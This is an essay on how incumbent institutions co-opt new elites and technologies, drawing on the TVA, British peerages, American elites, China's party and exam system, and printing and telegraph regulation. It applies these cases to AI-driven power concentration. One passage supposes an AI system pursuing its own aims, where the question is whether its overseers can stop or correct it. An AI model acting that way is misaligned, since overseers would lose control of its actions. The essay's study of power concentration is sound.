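# How incumbent institutions absorb new capabilities, and whether they could absorb the power that AI confers

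## What does it mean to co-opt a new capability?

An incumbent co-opts a potential rival by bringing it inside, giving it money, office or status while keeping the final say. The incumbent is whoever already holds power over some domain, such as a ruling class, a state or a dominant firm. The rival has a capability the incumbent does not control, which may be a skill, a technology or a way of organising people that changes what its holder can make, know or force others to do. Kings have made such bargains with bankers and generals, and large companies have made them with inventors. Governments are now working out what bargain to make with the firms that build artificial intelligence. The social-science use of "co-optation" goes back to a study of an American agency that built dams.

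Congress chartered the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 as a federal corporation to bring electricity and river navigation to a poor part of the southern United States. The TVA also had a farm programme, built largely around fertiliser. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the agency during the Second World War, and much of his book *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is about how this programme reached farmers. The valley already had a farm establishment made up of the state agricultural colleges, the extension services through which the colleges sent advisers into the counties, and the Farm Bureau, a lobby that mainly represented better-off farmers. These groups had influence with farmers and allies in Congress. The TVA had little of either, and Congress could abolish it. So the agency ran the programme through the colleges, filled its agricultural department with people who shared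 their outlook, and called the arrangement grass-roots democracy.

The bargain worked in that the TVA survived. Besharov and Khurana (2012), in *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*, credit it with winning over powerful local and national constituencies and holding off the agency's dissolution long enough for the electricity business to become established. In return, the TVA came to defend a fairly prosperous group of farmers and to oppose conservation policies that its founders had meant it to promote.

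The land around the reservoirs shows the change most plainly. In a 1936 report that the TVA still cites, its board told Congress that this land was "a protective belt" and that permanent control of it was critical to protecting the reservoirs. According to Fox's *Tennessee Valley Authority land policies*, the agency at first bought one and a half times as much land as it flooded. It then switched to buying land only where ownership was essential. Selznick attributed the switch to farm interests, who wanted good farmland in private hands and were by then arguing for this from inside the agency. Fox also lists a later policy of buying a wide margin around each reservoir, so this concession, at least, was not permanent.

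Selznick defined co-optation as "the process of absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy-determining structure" of an organisation to avert threats to its stability or existence. He distinguished two forms. In formal co-optation, the organisation gives people visible places, on committees or in local associations, because it needs to look legitimate or needs a channel to the public. Those people share responsibility for decisions but get little say in them. The farmers' associations that the TVA encouraged in the counties were mostly of this kind. In informal co-optation, the organisation adjusts its policy to an outside group that is strong enough to hurt it, usually without saying so publicly. The colleges influenced the TVA in this way, shaping its land policy although no statute gave them a vote on its board. The number of seats a group holds is therefore a poor measure of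 its influence. The two forms can overlap, however, as one of the TVA's three directors, Harcourt Morgan, was a former president of the University of Tennessee, the state's agricultural college.

Selznick's idea came from one agency, the TVA. *Desperately Seeking Selznick* tested it on performance data from 500 organisations over five years, and found that outside partners can tilt an organisation towards its more advantaged clients, which is roughly what happened in the valley. *Power Plays*, a later historical reanalysis of the TVA, gives conflict a much bigger part in the agency's early years, including what it calls "ruthless domination", so Selznick's picture of two sides adjusting to each other is probably somewhat too gentle.

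Company boards offer another check, though the evidence is thinner than one might expect. Scott and Davis, in *How Do Organizations Manage Their Relations with Other Organizations?*, sum up Selznick's argument as organisations "trading sovereignty for support". A firm could make that trade by giving a board seat to a supplier or customer on which it depends. Industries that trade more with each other do share more directors, but the pattern mostly fails among individual firms. When a shared director retired or died in the 1960s, the two companies rarely restored the link, though ties to banks followed a different pattern. In the 1990s fewer than 5 percent of large corporations had an executive of a major buyer or supplier on the board. The reason is that a supplier who sits on the board learns how much the company can afford to pay.

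### Who can overrule whom?

People use "co-opt" for almost any case in which someone powerful and someone new end up on the same side. One way to distinguish these cases is to ask who can overrule whom if the two sides disagree after the deal about something both care about.

- In co-optation the newcomer has a real share (pay, rank, part of the profits, some say over its own field), and the incumbent can still overrule it.
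- In seizure the incumbent can overrule the newcomer and has given it no share in power. A state that nationalises a firm against its owners' will is doing this.
- In capture the newcomer is inside and can overrule the incumbent, though the institution may keep its old name and ceremonies. The East India Company, which began by trading with the permission of India's rulers and ended by ruling much of the country, is a famous example.
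- In displacement the newcomer never came inside. It wins from outside, and the incumbent's objections stop mattering.

Co-optation and seizure are both forms of absorption, because in both the capability ends up under the incumbent's rules.

"Can overrule" has to mean "can overrule in practice", which often depends on the consequences of trying. A ruler may have the legal right to dismiss a general but no prospect of surviving the attempt. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) builds its account of how dictators deal with challengers around this point. It defines a ruler who hands out money and jobs as sharing spoils, and as sharing power only if the deal would also harm the ruler to break. Its clear example of spoils without power is the oil-rich Gulf monarchies, where citizens get well-paid public jobs, give up political organisation, and gain no means of stopping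 the ruler from changing his mind. Supporters likewise get spoils without power in a standard formal model of politics, where a ruler and a series of challengers bid for them round after round, and what they receive in one round gives them no hold over the ruler in the next.

Co-optation is safest for the incumbent when it keeps the final say, but a newcomer who sees this may find the offer poor, and a strong newcomer will want some guarantee. Meng and colleagues describe two kinds. The ruler can give the challenger an institutional lever, such as control over part of the policy agenda or a third party who enforces the deal. Or the challenger can keep the means of violence, such as a command in the army. Either guarantee can take more power from the ruler than he planned to give up. A small institutional concession can grow into a large one, and a commander with enough troops to defend his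 share of the spoils may have enough to take the rest. As the guarantee gets stronger, the incumbent's final say becomes harder to use, until at some point it is a formality and the incumbent has been captured. No sharp threshold separates co-optation from capture.

The answer can also differ by issue within the same organisation. The TVA's board kept the last word on electric power, but the colleges had it on farm policy for a while.

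Jordan is the first of two borderline cases that show how the test works. As Meng and colleagues recount, King Hussein offered the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist opposition movement, some influence over education and religious policy, and the movement went from denouncing the regime in the streets to making its demands in the legislature. The deal resembled power sharing in that influence over schools is more than a salary, but the king could still change the rules under which the Brotherhood won its seats. He did so by decree before the 1993 election, and the Brotherhood's party won fewer seats. Nothing the movement had gained let it stop him, so the deal was co-optation, and closer to the Gulf type than it first appeared.

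When Apple absorbed NeXT, it gained a capability it lacked, but its leaders lost control of the company to NeXT's founder. Apple had failed to build a modern operating system of its own, and in December 1996 it agreed to buy NeXT for about $400 million. Steve Jobs had founded NeXT, a small company, after leaving Apple in the 1980s, and he returned with it as an adviser. Within a year, the chief executive who made the deal and most of the old board were gone, and Jobs was running Apple. The deal was a capture from the point of view of the people in charge in 1996, but for Apple's shareholders it may have been the best purchase the company ever made.

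So one has to say who the incumbent is before applying the test. An organisation and its office-holders can fare very differently, and a claim that a ruling group "survived" by letting newcomers in may be true of only one of them.

### People and tools

Absorbing a new technology and absorbing a new elite are different tasks with different difficulties, though one acquisition can involve both. Apple bought NeXT for its software, and NeXT's founder, Steve Jobs, went on to become Apple's chief executive.

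An incumbent can gain people's skills by offering them something they want, such as a title, a salary or a good marriage, though they can still leave, organise or take over. A technology can't do any of those things, but the incumbent needs staff who understand it and money to reorganise around it. It often also has to overcome opposition from its own members whose position depends on the old way of doing things.

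An incumbent can therefore manage one of these and not the other. The TVA kept control of its dams but lost control of its farm programme to people from the colleges. Kodak had the opposite trouble. It easily kept its engineer Steven Sasson, who built a digital camera in 1975 and worked there for decades afterwards, but found it much harder to rebuild a company that depended on selling film. Kodak filed for bankruptcy in 2012, after digital photography had destroyed most of the film business.

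The classic theory of how ruling groups absorb people is the circulation of elites, developed by the Italian economist and sociologist Vilfredo Pareto in the early twentieth century. Pareto argued that parents can pass on power to their children much more reliably than ability. A ruling group that admits nobody therefore slowly fills up with people who are not up to the job, while able and ambitious people collect outside it, and he thought such a group was heading for revolution. Ruling groups last by admitting capable outsiders, which brings in their talent and deprives any opposition of its likely leaders.

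This is plausible but hard to test, because one can say of any fallen aristocracy that it admitted too few outsiders, or the wrong ones. After several generations of admissions, it is also unclear whether the same group is still in power, which is the Apple problem on a longer timescale. Finally, the theory is only about people. A ruling class can recruit very well and still recruit people who have mastered the last generation's skills, in which case a new technology may leave all of them unprepared at once.

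### Whom could AI empower?

With AI, the newcomer could be several quite different things. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". This is close to the overruling test. Most of the candidates for the newcomer come from their account of how AI might shift power.

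AI companies and their leaders are the most obvious. A company could build up a lead in capability gradually, or pull ahead suddenly if its AI systems became able to improve themselves. The incumbents facing it are states, and also the large firms that own what AI runs on. On Stead and Hobbs's figures, Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google between them control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. An AI company without chips or data centres of its own has to come to terms with firms like these, which gives the incumbents something to bargain with. (Google is on both sides of this, since it also builds leading AI models.)

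Officials inside a state are a less obvious case. Heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior civil servants to carry out their orders, and these people could refuse or stage a coup. A leader with loyal AI systems might need far fewer of them. Stead and Hobbs make the same point about chief executives, who have had to keep the support of boards and senior managers. An official is already an insider, so there is nobody to co-opt. The danger is that the official captures the rest of the state, which is the incumbent here and includes the courts, the legislature and the official's own colleagues.

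The idea of co-optation fits rival states badly. A country with a large enough lead in AI might be able to overrule others through economic weight or military force. But no authority above states could give that country a share of power while keeping the final say. States can ally, trade access to technology, or try to deny it to each other, and only some of that resembles co-optation.

Stead and Hobbs treat AI as a tool that people use, which is reasonable for most present purposes. But a system that pursued its own aims would not be a tool in the ordinary sense, and it is far from clear what salary or title could mean to it. The idea of a share is therefore harder to apply to such a system than the test of whether the people responsible for it can stop it, correct it, or reverse its decisions when its aims conflict with theirs.

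Stead and Hobbs worry most that a single actor or a small group could use AI to disempower most people in a way that nobody could later contest or undo, which would permanently settle who can overrule whom.

Whether co-optation could prevent that depends first on whether absorption worked in the past, for whom and for how long, and then on whether the conditions that made it work hold for AI. The TVA's bargain depended on each side having something the other needed, and on neither side's strength changing much while the deal lasted. If one side expects to be far stronger in a year, the promises it makes today are less credible, which the literature calls the commitment problem. AI may make its holders stronger very quickly.

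## How have ruling groups absorbed new elites, and did it keep them in power?

Britain is the usual example of a ruling class that survived by letting newcomers in, but that explanation now looks weak. British landowners kept their estates, their titles and the House of Lords through the industrial revolution, while the French nobility lost its legal privileges in 1789. Historians long attributed the difference to the fact that a rich Englishman could buy land and his family would eventually join the ruling class. The same mistake is possible in every other case, because it is easy to credit co-optation for the survival of a group that would have survived anyway.

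### Titles

A British peerage was a hereditary title, from baron up to duke, that carried a seat in the House of Lords. Only one person held each title at a time, and it normally passed to the eldest son, so the rest of the family were legally commoners. This kept the peerage small. According to *The Evolution of the British Aristocracy in the Twentieth Century*, Britain had about 300 peers in 1789, while France had roughly 250,000 nobles. Governments continued to limit new peerages for a century afterwards. In Hansard (1919), Parliament's official record, a speaker in the Lords counted 39 additions under Gladstone's government of 1868 to 1874 and 29 under Disraeli's, the next government.

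For most of the industrial revolution, ministers did not use peerages to win over the new rich, although the titles were scarce and cost nothing to grant. They created perhaps 400 to 500 peerages between 1780 and 1880. Between 20 and 25 went to Lord Chancellors, the heads of the judiciary, and at most another 20 to men who had made their money in trade, banking or some other middle-class pursuit. The first manufacturer to receive one was the cotton-mill owner Edward Strutt, in 1856, and he had studied at Cambridge and married a bishop's daughter. Until the mid-1880s the Crown gave peerages only to Anglicans and Scottish Presbyterians, which excluded the large part of the northern business class that belonged to other Protestant churches. McCahill and Wasson (2003), in *The New Peerage*, found that recruitment sped up after 1782 and included men from humbler backgrounds, but hardly any of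 them owned factories.

Then the policy changed quickly. Between 1880 and 1945, nearly half of all new peers were businessmen, 236 in total, including brewers, shipowners and newspaper proprietors. Fifty-two of these businessmen left estates of £1 million or more, about a tenth of the male millionaires who died in Britain in those years. The new rich clearly wanted titles, since under David Lloyd George, prime minister from 1916 to 1922, party agents sold them fairly openly to raise campaign money.

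Newcomers could also enter the ruling group by buying land, and Lawrence Stone and Jeanne Fawtier Stone's *An Open Elite? England 1540–1880* (1984) measures how often they did. It traces who owned the country houses in Hertfordshire, next to London; rural Northamptonshire; and Northumberland, in the far north, with its coal mines and shipyards. The Stones reasoned that a family needed such a house to belong to the local ruling group, so they counted owners who had bought their way in as newcomers. According to the London Review of Books, newcomers were never more than a third of owners in Hertfordshire and almost always under a fifth elsewhere. Most had grown rich from government office, law or finance. Fewer than 10 percent of the major landowners of 1870 had joined the group since 1780, according to the New York Review of Books, and only a tiny fraction of those newcomers were industrialists.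 No Birmingham businessman bought a country house in nearby Northamptonshire during the 340 years studied.

Critics accepted some of this argument. The New York reviewer pointed out that the Stones had set their bar for a great landowner at about 3,000 acres, when self-made men mostly bought smaller estates, and that they had left out the industrial counties of Lancashire, Yorkshire and Staffordshire. *The English Landed Elite, 1540–1879* (1985) is a more hostile review that uses the Stones' own tables against them. The tables list 459 purchasers and 1,377 inheritors, so one owner in four had bought in. Half of the newcomer families lasted four generations or more, against 55 percent for the class as a whole, which hardly fits the claim that newcomers did not stay. However, 18 percent of purchasers sold because they had no heir, compared with 7 percent of inheritors. The safest conclusion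 is that England's landed class was moderately open to lawyers, officials and financiers, and nearly closed to industrialists during the century when industry was transforming the country.

The landowners kept their position through that century partly by careful inheritance. A contract called the strict settlement stopped an heir from selling the estate, and when a male line died out, a cousin or a daughter's husband would take the family surname along with the house. By the mid-nineteenth century a fifth of the great families of Northumberland had changed names in this way. Landowners also held things the new industries needed. Many peers had coal under their fields, or land on which towns, docks and railways had to be built. The Grosvenor family's once almost worthless fields west of London became Mayfair and Chelsea, and the duke who owned them died in 1899 worth an estimated £14 million.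 Economists call such things complementary assets, meaning what a new technology needs from others before it can make a profit. Britain's landowners took a large share of the income from industry without admitting many industrialists to their ranks, and conceded wider voting rights in stages.

The large intake of businessmen came after 1880, when farm incomes were falling and the landed class was already in trouble, and it did not rescue that class. In 1911 the Commons stripped the Lords of its veto over most legislation, leaving it a power of delay. As an institution, the House of Lords did much better. The Labour Party came to office in 1924 committed to ending hereditary privilege, but its first prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, created four Labour peers that year and 20 more in his second government. By the 1950s Labour was still short of peers because many trade unionists refused a hereditary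 title, on principle or because they thought it ridiculous. The solution was the life peerage, a title that dies with its holder. A few senior judges had held life peerages since 1876, and in 1958 a Conservative government opened them to men and women generally. Labour began using them almost at once. This is one of the more successful co-optations on record if the incumbent is the institution, but not if it is the landed families of 1850, who lost their power.

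### Schools and marriage

American industrialists reached the top of national politics much faster than British ones. Tanner Greer's essay *The Making of a Techno-Nationalist Elite* (American Affairs, 2025) describes how. Before the Civil War, the United States had several regional upper classes that rarely mixed. The leading families of Boston, New York, Philadelphia and Charleston seldom married outside their own states, and more than 70 percent of Harvard students came from New England. Southern planters had the most influence in national politics and disliked tariffs, national banking and factories. The richest northerners were cotton merchants and textile-mill owners who needed southern cotton, so they mostly went along with the planters.

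The war of 1861 to 1865 ended this. The planters seceded and lost both the war and the slaves who had made up most of their wealth. In the North, the war brought together the old families of the north-eastern cities, by now Republicans, and the manufacturers and bankers who supplied and financed the army. They worked together on army staffs and relief commissions, and met in the Union League Clubs that prominent citizens founded in the big cities to support the war. Frederick Law Olmsted, who founded the New York club, wanted its members to include both men with old colonial names and rich young men "who don't understand what their place can be in American society". Finance was changing quickly too, and half of New York's ten largest banks in 1870 had not existed before the war.

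Schooling and marriage made the connection between the governing and industrial families permanent. In the 1880s established boarding schools such as St. Paul's began to recruit the sons of industrialists from New York, Pennsylvania and Ohio, and new schools followed, including Groton in 1884, Hotchkiss in 1892 and Choate in 1896. Harvard began to hold its entrance examination outside Boston, and by 1880 candidates were taking it as far away as California. John Hay, for example, a secretary of state who never held a corporate job, married the daughter of an Ohio railway magnate. Railway and electricity executives filled several posts in Theodore Roosevelt's cabinet in the 1900s, alongside lawyers who had made their names in industry. Congress had meanwhile given railway and telegraph companies more than 120 million acres of land and protected manufacturers with high tariffs. Greer argues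 that by the end of this period the governing and industrial families were the same people, and that they led the country for about seventy years.

Kabaservice (2026), in *What Silicon Valley can learn from the Eastern Establishment*, accepts that the old and new elites merged but doubts that the merged class ruled for seventy years. Following the sociologist E. Digby Baltzell, he calls the merger mutual absorption. The old families admitted the industrialists, who paid for schools where their sons learned the old families' manners and idea of public service. But the merged class never ruled unopposed. Farmers, labour unions and urban reformers organised against it. The Supreme Court upheld the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911, and Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913 so that the country would no longer depend on a few bankers in a financial panic. Republican presidents supported much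 of this, so the establishment could not rely even on the party that was supposed to serve it.

Kabaservice's most useful evidence concerns Corning Glass Works, because it gives some idea of how long absorption takes. Amory Houghton Jr., who ran the firm in the late nineteenth century, had a high-school education, lived in fear of his creditors, and reportedly swore that no college graduate would ever work for him. He hardly seems a member of any national elite. His son Alanson went to St. Paul's and Harvard, tripled the size of the firm, and became a congressman and then ambassador to Germany and to Britain. The father already had the capability, but the establishment took in the son, some thirty years later.

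"Merger" is probably a better word for this than "co-optation", because by 1900 it is hard to find an issue on which the old Boston and New York families could have overruled the railway and steel interests. The group that did the absorbing was also new to national power, having just displaced the planters in a war, so this history is very weak evidence on whether admitting newcomers preserves a ruling group. If anything, admission on merit eventually dissolved this one. Baltzell complained in 1964 that the establishment was hardening into a caste by refusing talented people who were not Protestants. When Harvard and Yale did begin to admit students on merit in the middle of the century, they gave up much of the class's control over who would succeed it.

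Both writers have present-day technology billionaires in mind, as does Hecker (2026) in *The technologists who would rule*, a sympathetic reply to Greer. Hecker thinks these billionaires have plenty of money but no party and few shared institutions. In the nineteenth century, a small party could build influence through "fusion", listing a major party's candidate as its own on the ballot, but the two major parties have since outlawed this in all but two states. Hecker also doubts that the old boarding schools will do for technology families what they did for the Houghtons. He expects newer schools, such as the software-based Alpha School chain, to take that role, partly because the established rich will keep sending their children to the traditional ones. If he is right, the two groups will raise their children separately, and nothing like the American merger of the 1880s is under way.

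### Party membership and profitable seats

Absorbing a new elite was harder for the Chinese Communist Party, because its doctrine treated capitalists as the enemy. Market reforms had produced a large class of private business owners by the late 1980s, and after the mass protests of 1989 the party barred them from joining. On 1 July 2001 the party leader, Jiang Zemin, proposed letting them in, and a party congress wrote the change into the party's constitution the following year. Official surveys suggest that about a fifth of private business owners were party members in 2000 and about a third by 2004.

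Much of that increase came from owners who had joined the party first and gone into business later, often by buying the state firm they had been managing. Bruce Dickson, in *Red Capitalists in China* (2003), surveyed business owners and local officials in the late 1990s and found little sign that the owners wanted to change the political system, in which they were already doing well. The party therefore guarded against a rival elite by letting its own members become rich as well as by admitting people who had already done so.

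Ant Group's case shows the limits of the bargain. Ant ran Alipay, a payments and lending app with hundreds of millions of users, and in November 2020 it was about to sell shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong for at least $34 billion, in what would have been the largest share sale ever. Its controlling shareholder was Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, whom the party's newspaper had publicly identified as a party member two years earlier. On 24 October, Ma accused Chinese banks in a speech of thinking like pawnshops and regulators of holding back innovation. Regulators summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale the next day, two days before trading was due to start. Alibaba later paid a fine of 18.2 billion yuan. In January 2023, Ma gave up control of Ant, and his share of the votes fell from more than half to about 6 percent.

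Chinese regulators had an ordinary reason to act. Banks had put up nearly all the money for the loans Ant arranged, so Ant earned fees while the banks carried the risk. New draft rules would have made Ant fund far more of its lending itself. But regulators had known about this arrangement for years, so the timing was probably not a coincidence. Either way, the state could clearly overrule Ma. He kept most of his fortune but lost his independence. In February 2025 Xi Jinping, the party's leader, invited him to a meeting with prominent business figures, which suggests that the party still wanted people like him inside the system.

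Most business owners never test the limits, and they profit from the bargain. Rory Truex (2014), in *The Returns to Office in a "Rubber Stamp" Parliament*, tried to measure how much they gain from a seat in the National People's Congress, China's parliament. He found that more than 500 of its roughly 3,000 deputies were heads of companies. Because the party gives seats to people who are already successful, he reweighted the comparison companies so that, on average, they matched the deputies' companies on financial characteristics from before the Congress of 2008 to 2012 began, then followed both groups through it. He estimated that a seat added about 1.5 percentage points a year to a company's stock-market return and 3 to 4 points to its operating profit margin.

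The gain seems to have come mainly from reputation, since outsiders treated a seat as a sign of official backing, and much less from influence over policy. The seat therefore brought material benefits without power, like a public-sector job in the Gulf monarchies. Truex's method accounts for the financial differences he could observe, but it cannot rule out that officials picked companies they had private reasons to expect would do well. It also measures what the newcomers received, not whether giving them seats helped the party survive.

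### When rulers choose whom to let in

Historians and political scientists study how China's ruling party and Britain's House of Lords absorbed new elites largely because both institutions have survived. Rulers who offered new elites similar positions and fell a year later get much less attention. Rulers also choose when to make these offers. Dictators who share out ministries are often in danger, so simply comparing them with rulers who don't could make co-optation look useless, or even harmful, when it in fact helps a good deal. Very secure rulers can also be generous at little risk, which would bias the comparison the other way.

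In *Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats* (2007), Jennifer Gandhi and Adam Przeworski studied dictators around the world in the decades after the Second World War, including the many who lost power. Many dictators allow parties and a legislature that cannot remove them. Gandhi and Przeworski argued that these institutions exist largely to co-opt opponents by giving them a place to ask for concessions without protesting in the streets, as the Muslim Brotherhood did in Jordan's parliament.

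Gandhi and Przeworski argue that a ruler who faces stronger opposition needs to concede more. They therefore estimated how much each ruler would be expected to concede in his circumstances, rather than simply testing whether dictators with more parties in the legislature lasted longer. Rulers who conceded less than expected lost power sooner. The data include rulers who fell, not just survivors, and estimating the need for concessions first partly addresses concerns about their timing. But the result depends on the accuracy of that estimate. A ruler may also concede too little because he is badly informed or quarrelling with his own army, and either could bring him down whatever he offered the opposition.

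African presidents who have to win multiparty elections often appoint opposition politicians as ministers. *Democratic Subversion* (Leonardo Arriola, Jed DeVaro and Anne Meng, 2021) followed countries over time and found that when a president appointed more of these politicians, the opposition was more divided at the next election. One likely reason is that politicians who run a respectable campaign of their own can hope for a cabinet post, so fewer of them step aside for a joint candidate. The president then doesn't need to win over opposition voters, as long as enough candidates split their votes.

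Because the comparison follows each country over time, permanent differences between countries, such as oil wealth or colonial history, cannot explain the result. But presidents choose when to recruit opponents, and might do so when the opposition is already falling apart. The effect is also an average, and the tactic can backfire. Kenya's president Daniel arap Moi brought the opposition leader Raila Odinga into his cabinet in 2001 and merged their parties the next year. When Moi then chose someone else as his successor, Odinga left, took a large part of the ruling party with him, and helped the opposition win the 2002 election.

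### Taking the offer away

The best evidence comes from China, where a ruler closed a route into the elite in a way that had little to do with local politics. For about 1,300 years Chinese dynasties recruited their elite by written examination. Men who passed the first level joined the gentry, who were exempt from tax and corporal punishment and earned their living by managing local affairs, teaching or assisting officials. The higher levels led to government posts. Almost any man could enter as often as he liked, and his sons could not inherit his degree. In the middle of the Qing dynasty, which ruled from 1644, at least two million men registered for each round of the first-level exam, which had about 30,000 places. The exam was somewhat less open in practice than in principle, because an average family needed about an acre and a half of land to support one candidate, and only 30 to 40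 percent of households had that much.

This system seems to fit Pareto's theory closely, since it drew in able outsiders and deprived any opposition of leaders. It also disappointed many people. Hong Xiuquan, who led the Taiping Rebellion of 1850 to 1864, one of the deadliest civil wars in history, had failed the exam repeatedly. The dynasty responded by offering more places, raising quotas to reward regions that contributed to the fight against him.

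On 2 September 1905 the government abolished the exam. Bai and Jia (2016), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, used that decision to study what happens when a regime stops recruiting in this way. They compared prefectures, the administrative districts below the province, each of which had a fixed number of first-level places. Each county in a prefecture received a set quota, most often 8, 12, 15 or 20 places, with some extra for the prefecture as a whole, and the government hardly ever updated these numbers as populations changed. Two prefectures in the same province could therefore offer very different chances of entering the elite. If losing those chances made men turn against the dynasty, prefectures that had offered better chances should have produced more revolutionaries after 1905, but not before.

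To check this, Bai and Jia traced the home prefectures of 1,277 members of the main revolutionary organisations between 1900 and 1906 and compared all 262 prefectures before and after the abolition. Their equation, slightly simplified, is

$$R_{p,t} = \beta \,\bigl(\ln q_p \times \text{Post}_t\bigr) + \text{controls} + \lambda_p + \gamma_t + \varepsilon_{p,t}$$

Here $R_{p,t}$ is 1 if anyone from prefecture $p$ joined a revolutionary group in year $t$, $q_p$ is the number of exam places per head, and $\text{Post}_t$ is 1 for 1905 and 1906. The term $\lambda_p$ controls for anything permanent about a prefecture, such as a rebellious tradition, and $\gamma_t$ controls for anything that affected all of China in a given year. The regression also allows each province to follow its own course over time. The coefficient $\beta$ measures the extra rise in revolutionary activity after the abolition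 in prefectures that had more exam places per head.

In the 2015 working-paper version, a one-standard-deviation increase in the logged quota, or about twice as many places per head, raised a prefecture's chance of producing a revolutionary in a given year by 7.7 percentage points. The average chance was 16 percent. The same difference in quotas was associated with a 5-point higher chance of an early uprising in 1911, when the dynasty fell, against an average of 15 percent. Before September 1905, prefectures with high and low quotas had shown no difference in trend.

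Bai and Jia also tested other explanations. Areas with many exam candidates might have been more hostile to foreigners or readier to fight, but quotas had no relation to where the Boxer Rebellion broke out in 1899 to 1901. Something about prosperous regions might also have mattered more after 1905 than before, so they looked for differences in quotas that were unrelated to prosperity. Counties tended to form around rivers, and each county received a block of exam places, so a prefecture with many small rivers ended up with more places for the same total length of river. They found the same result using only the variation in quotas that came from small rivers, and again using short-run changes in exam success before 1425, when the quota system began. Historical evidence about ruling groups is unlikely to come much closer to a controlled test.

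Comparing prefectures cannot show how much abolishing the exam weakened the dynasty everywhere, or whether the Qing would have lasted with the exam in place. The dynasty had also lost several wars to foreign powers, owed large indemnities, and belonged to the Manchu minority, whom many Chinese resented. The 1,277 people named were members of national organisations, and were probably more educated than the people who followed them. A revolutionary leader, Hu Hanmin, later asked, "who would have followed the revolution if the exam were not abolished?" His remark fits the data, but a successful revolutionary might say this afterwards in any case.

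The evidence suggests that opposition to the dynasty came more from men who had hoped to pass the exam and now never would than from existing gentry defending their position. This changes Pareto's argument somewhat, because in China the prospect of admission seems to have kept far more people loyal than admission itself, while the rulers gave up very little. A man in an average prefecture who sat the exam ten times had about a 0.25% chance of passing.

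The exam had also restrained people who were already in the gentry. The gentry collected local surtaxes that paid for public works, and a member who stole from them risked losing his chance of a higher degree. Hao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *The Making of Bad Gentry*, argue that abolishing the exam removed this reason to behave well. They used protests against local elites between 1902 and 1911 as a sign of bad local government, and found that protests rose more after the abolition in places where the prospects of promotion had been better. Protests are a rougher measure than a list of revolutionaries, since people protest for many reasons, but this evidence concerns a different group and points in the same direction.

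The government wanted an elite that knew engineering and science, which the exam ignored in favour of the Confucian classics, and Japan's defeat of Russia in 1905 convinced it that modern schools won wars. It had not meant to close the elite, but the new route favoured families who were already rich because it rewarded study abroad, which few others could afford. The original plan, approved in January 1904, was to phase the exam out over ten years. The officials who urged immediate abolition admitted that China had too little money for the new schools and no teachers for the modern subjects, and that training the people it needed would take more than ten years. They went ahead because they thought waiting would be more dangerous while stronger neighbours were pressing on the country.

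## How have states absorbed new technologies?

The Qing officials of 1905 knew which skills China lacked but had no quick way to get them. States have done better when the new capability already existed on their own territory, among people who needed something from the government. Printing in England, the telegraph in Britain, and radio and atomic energy in the United States all ended up under state control of some kind. English rulers took about eighty years to reach a settled arrangement for printing, while Congress reached one for atomic energy less than eight years after the discovery of nuclear fission. Because the state gained control in all four cases, they are weak evidence of how often such attempts fail.

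### Printing: a charter

William Caxton, an English merchant who had learned to print on the Continent, set up England's first press at Westminster in 1476. The Crown at first treated printing as a useful import. In 1484 Parliament exempted foreign printers and booksellers from its new restrictions on alien traders, and the king soon had an official printer. Printing became a political problem in the 1520s, when Protestants abroad printed William Tyndale's English New Testament and smuggled it in. Henry VIII banned particular books, and in 1538 he required official permission to print any book in English.

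London's scribes, bookbinders and booksellers had formed a guild in 1403, and its members became known as stationers. They asked Henry VIII for a royal charter in 1542 without success, but his daughter Mary I granted one in 1557. According to Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, the charter let the stationers own property as a corporation and govern their own members. Its most valuable provision allowed only members and people with a separate royal licence to print anything for sale in England. The Stationers' Company could also search premises for seditious or heretical books, according to Shakespeare Documented, an online archive.

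The stationers used their new powers largely to regulate one another. A member who wanted to print a book had to get a licence from the Company's wardens and enter it in a register, which gave him the sole right to print the book. In December 1557 the wardens fined a printer named Robert Caley four shillings for skipping this step. Authors got no such right, because only members could hold it.

The Stationers' Company today explains the charter as the Crown's attempt to control a potentially subversive technology. The preamble supports this, with Mary complaining of "seditious and heretical books". But Deazley gives good reasons to doubt that the Crown got much policing in return for the monopoly. Mary had to issue another proclamation against heretical books a year later. When her Protestant half-sister Elizabeth I confirmed the charter in 1559, she left in the passage about defending Catholic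 doctrine, which she is unlikely to have done if she saw the Company mainly as a censor. Of about 1,600 entries in the register between 1557 and 1571, only about 50 record approval by a bishop or other official. The Crown did most of its censoring by other means, including eleven statutes on treason and sedition and eleven proclamations during Elizabeth's reign. The stationers had probably sought the charter for ordinary commercial reasons, and at first they gained more from it than the Crown did.

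The Crown later gained more control over printing through the Stationers' Company. In 1586 the Star Chamber, a royal court, added its own penalties for breaking the Company's rules, as Deazley (2008) describes in *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586*. The court also confined printing to London, apart from one press at each of the two universities. In the 1580s, 42 percent of entries in the Company's register recorded church approval, up from 3 percent in the 1560s.

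The Crown kept the final say over content. In 1599 the archbishop of Canterbury and the bishop of London ordered the burning of books that the Stationers' Company had licensed. The Company decided who could print and who owned each title. It lost most of this power when Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695, and in 1710 Parliament gave authors a copyright of their own.

### The telegraph: an emergency power, then a purchase

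In 1816 the inventor Francis Ronalds offered the British Admiralty an electric telegraph he had built in his London garden. The Admiralty already had a chain of visual signalling stations and saw no need for the telegraph. William Fothergill Cooke and Charles Wheatstone patented a more practical version on 12 June 1837, and the Great Western Railway began using it the following year. Cooke and the financier John Lewis Ricardo then set up a company to offer telegraph service to the public, and Parliament authorised it in the Electric Telegraph Company's Act 1846.

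The state took an interest in the telegraph from the start, but only for emergencies. The Home Secretary could take over the company's telegraphs for a week or longer during unrest, and Grace's Guide records that the government did so in April 1848 to obstruct the Chartists, who were campaigning for working men's right to vote. In July an MP asked whether the government could stop people spreading false news by telegraph. According to Hansard, the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, replied that he could take possession of the machinery, but that the government would have to pay the company and he would use the power only in extraordinary circumstances.

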